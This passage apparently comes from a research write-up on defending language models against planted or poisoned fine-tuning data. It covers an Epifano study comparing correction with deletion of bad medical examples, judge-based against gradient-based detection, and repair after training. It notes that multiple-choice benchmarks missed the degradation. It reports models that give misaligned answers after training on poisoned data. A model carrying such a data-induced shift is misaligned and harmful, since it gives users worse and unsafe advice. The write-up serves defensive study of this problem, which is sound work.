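Correction also improved the model's medical answers. On 200 questions kept out of training, a judge model scored the answers 17.3 points higher (out of 100) after training on the corrected data than after training on the untouched data. Deletion raised the score by only 4.5 points, because it removes bad examples without adding good ones.

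Multiple-choice tests showed none of this. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, every model Epifano tested scored within 0.31 points of the original Qwen model. But when GPT-4o judged the written answers, the original model scored 93 out of 100 and the models trained on the untouched mixture scored between 36 and 40. A model can still choose the right option on an exam after its written advice has become much worse, so unchanged scores on MMLU or MMLU-Pro are weaker evidence than they seem that a model is still as useful.

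False positives also seem to matter less with correction, because the developer replaces a wrongly flagged example instead of deleting it. In one test, Epifano corrected 685 examples chosen at random from the whole dataset, about half of them ordinary conversations. The rate of misaligned answers was 25.7%, close to the 24.8% after correcting 685 bad examples. A developer who corrects examples could therefore use a looser threshold than one who deletes them, though each correction takes some compute.

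Epifano tried a gradient-based method and a language-model judge for choosing which examples to correct. Scoring the dataset with the full set of gradient-based and related methods took 11.7 hours on one graphics processor, and checking the rankings took 20 more training runs. The judge cost a few dollars. The gradient method's 685 highest-ranked examples included 159 ordinary conversations, while the judge's 685 included only one. Correcting the judge's choices lowered the rate to 22.3%, compared with 25.1% for the gradient method's choices.

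Correct answers can also repair a model that has already trained on the bad data. After 107 further training steps on the 1,712 corrected examples, the rate fell from 28.5% to 2.4%. Correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%, and ordinary conversations to 14.9%. A developer who discovers a shift after training may therefore be able to repair it by knowing only its subject, without finding the planted examples. However, Epifano cites work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which later training on harmless data removed misalignment from answers to these questions but not from answers to prompts that resembled the original training data. Epifano did not test for this.

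The method also works only where there is a visible error to correct, and some planted data, such as the short answers in *Phantom Transfer*, mostly has none. A developer could instead have a trusted model answer all the prompts again, much as Draganov and colleagues did to make their clean comparison data. But if the developer bought the original answers because they were better than its own models could write, replacing them would lose the quality it paid for.
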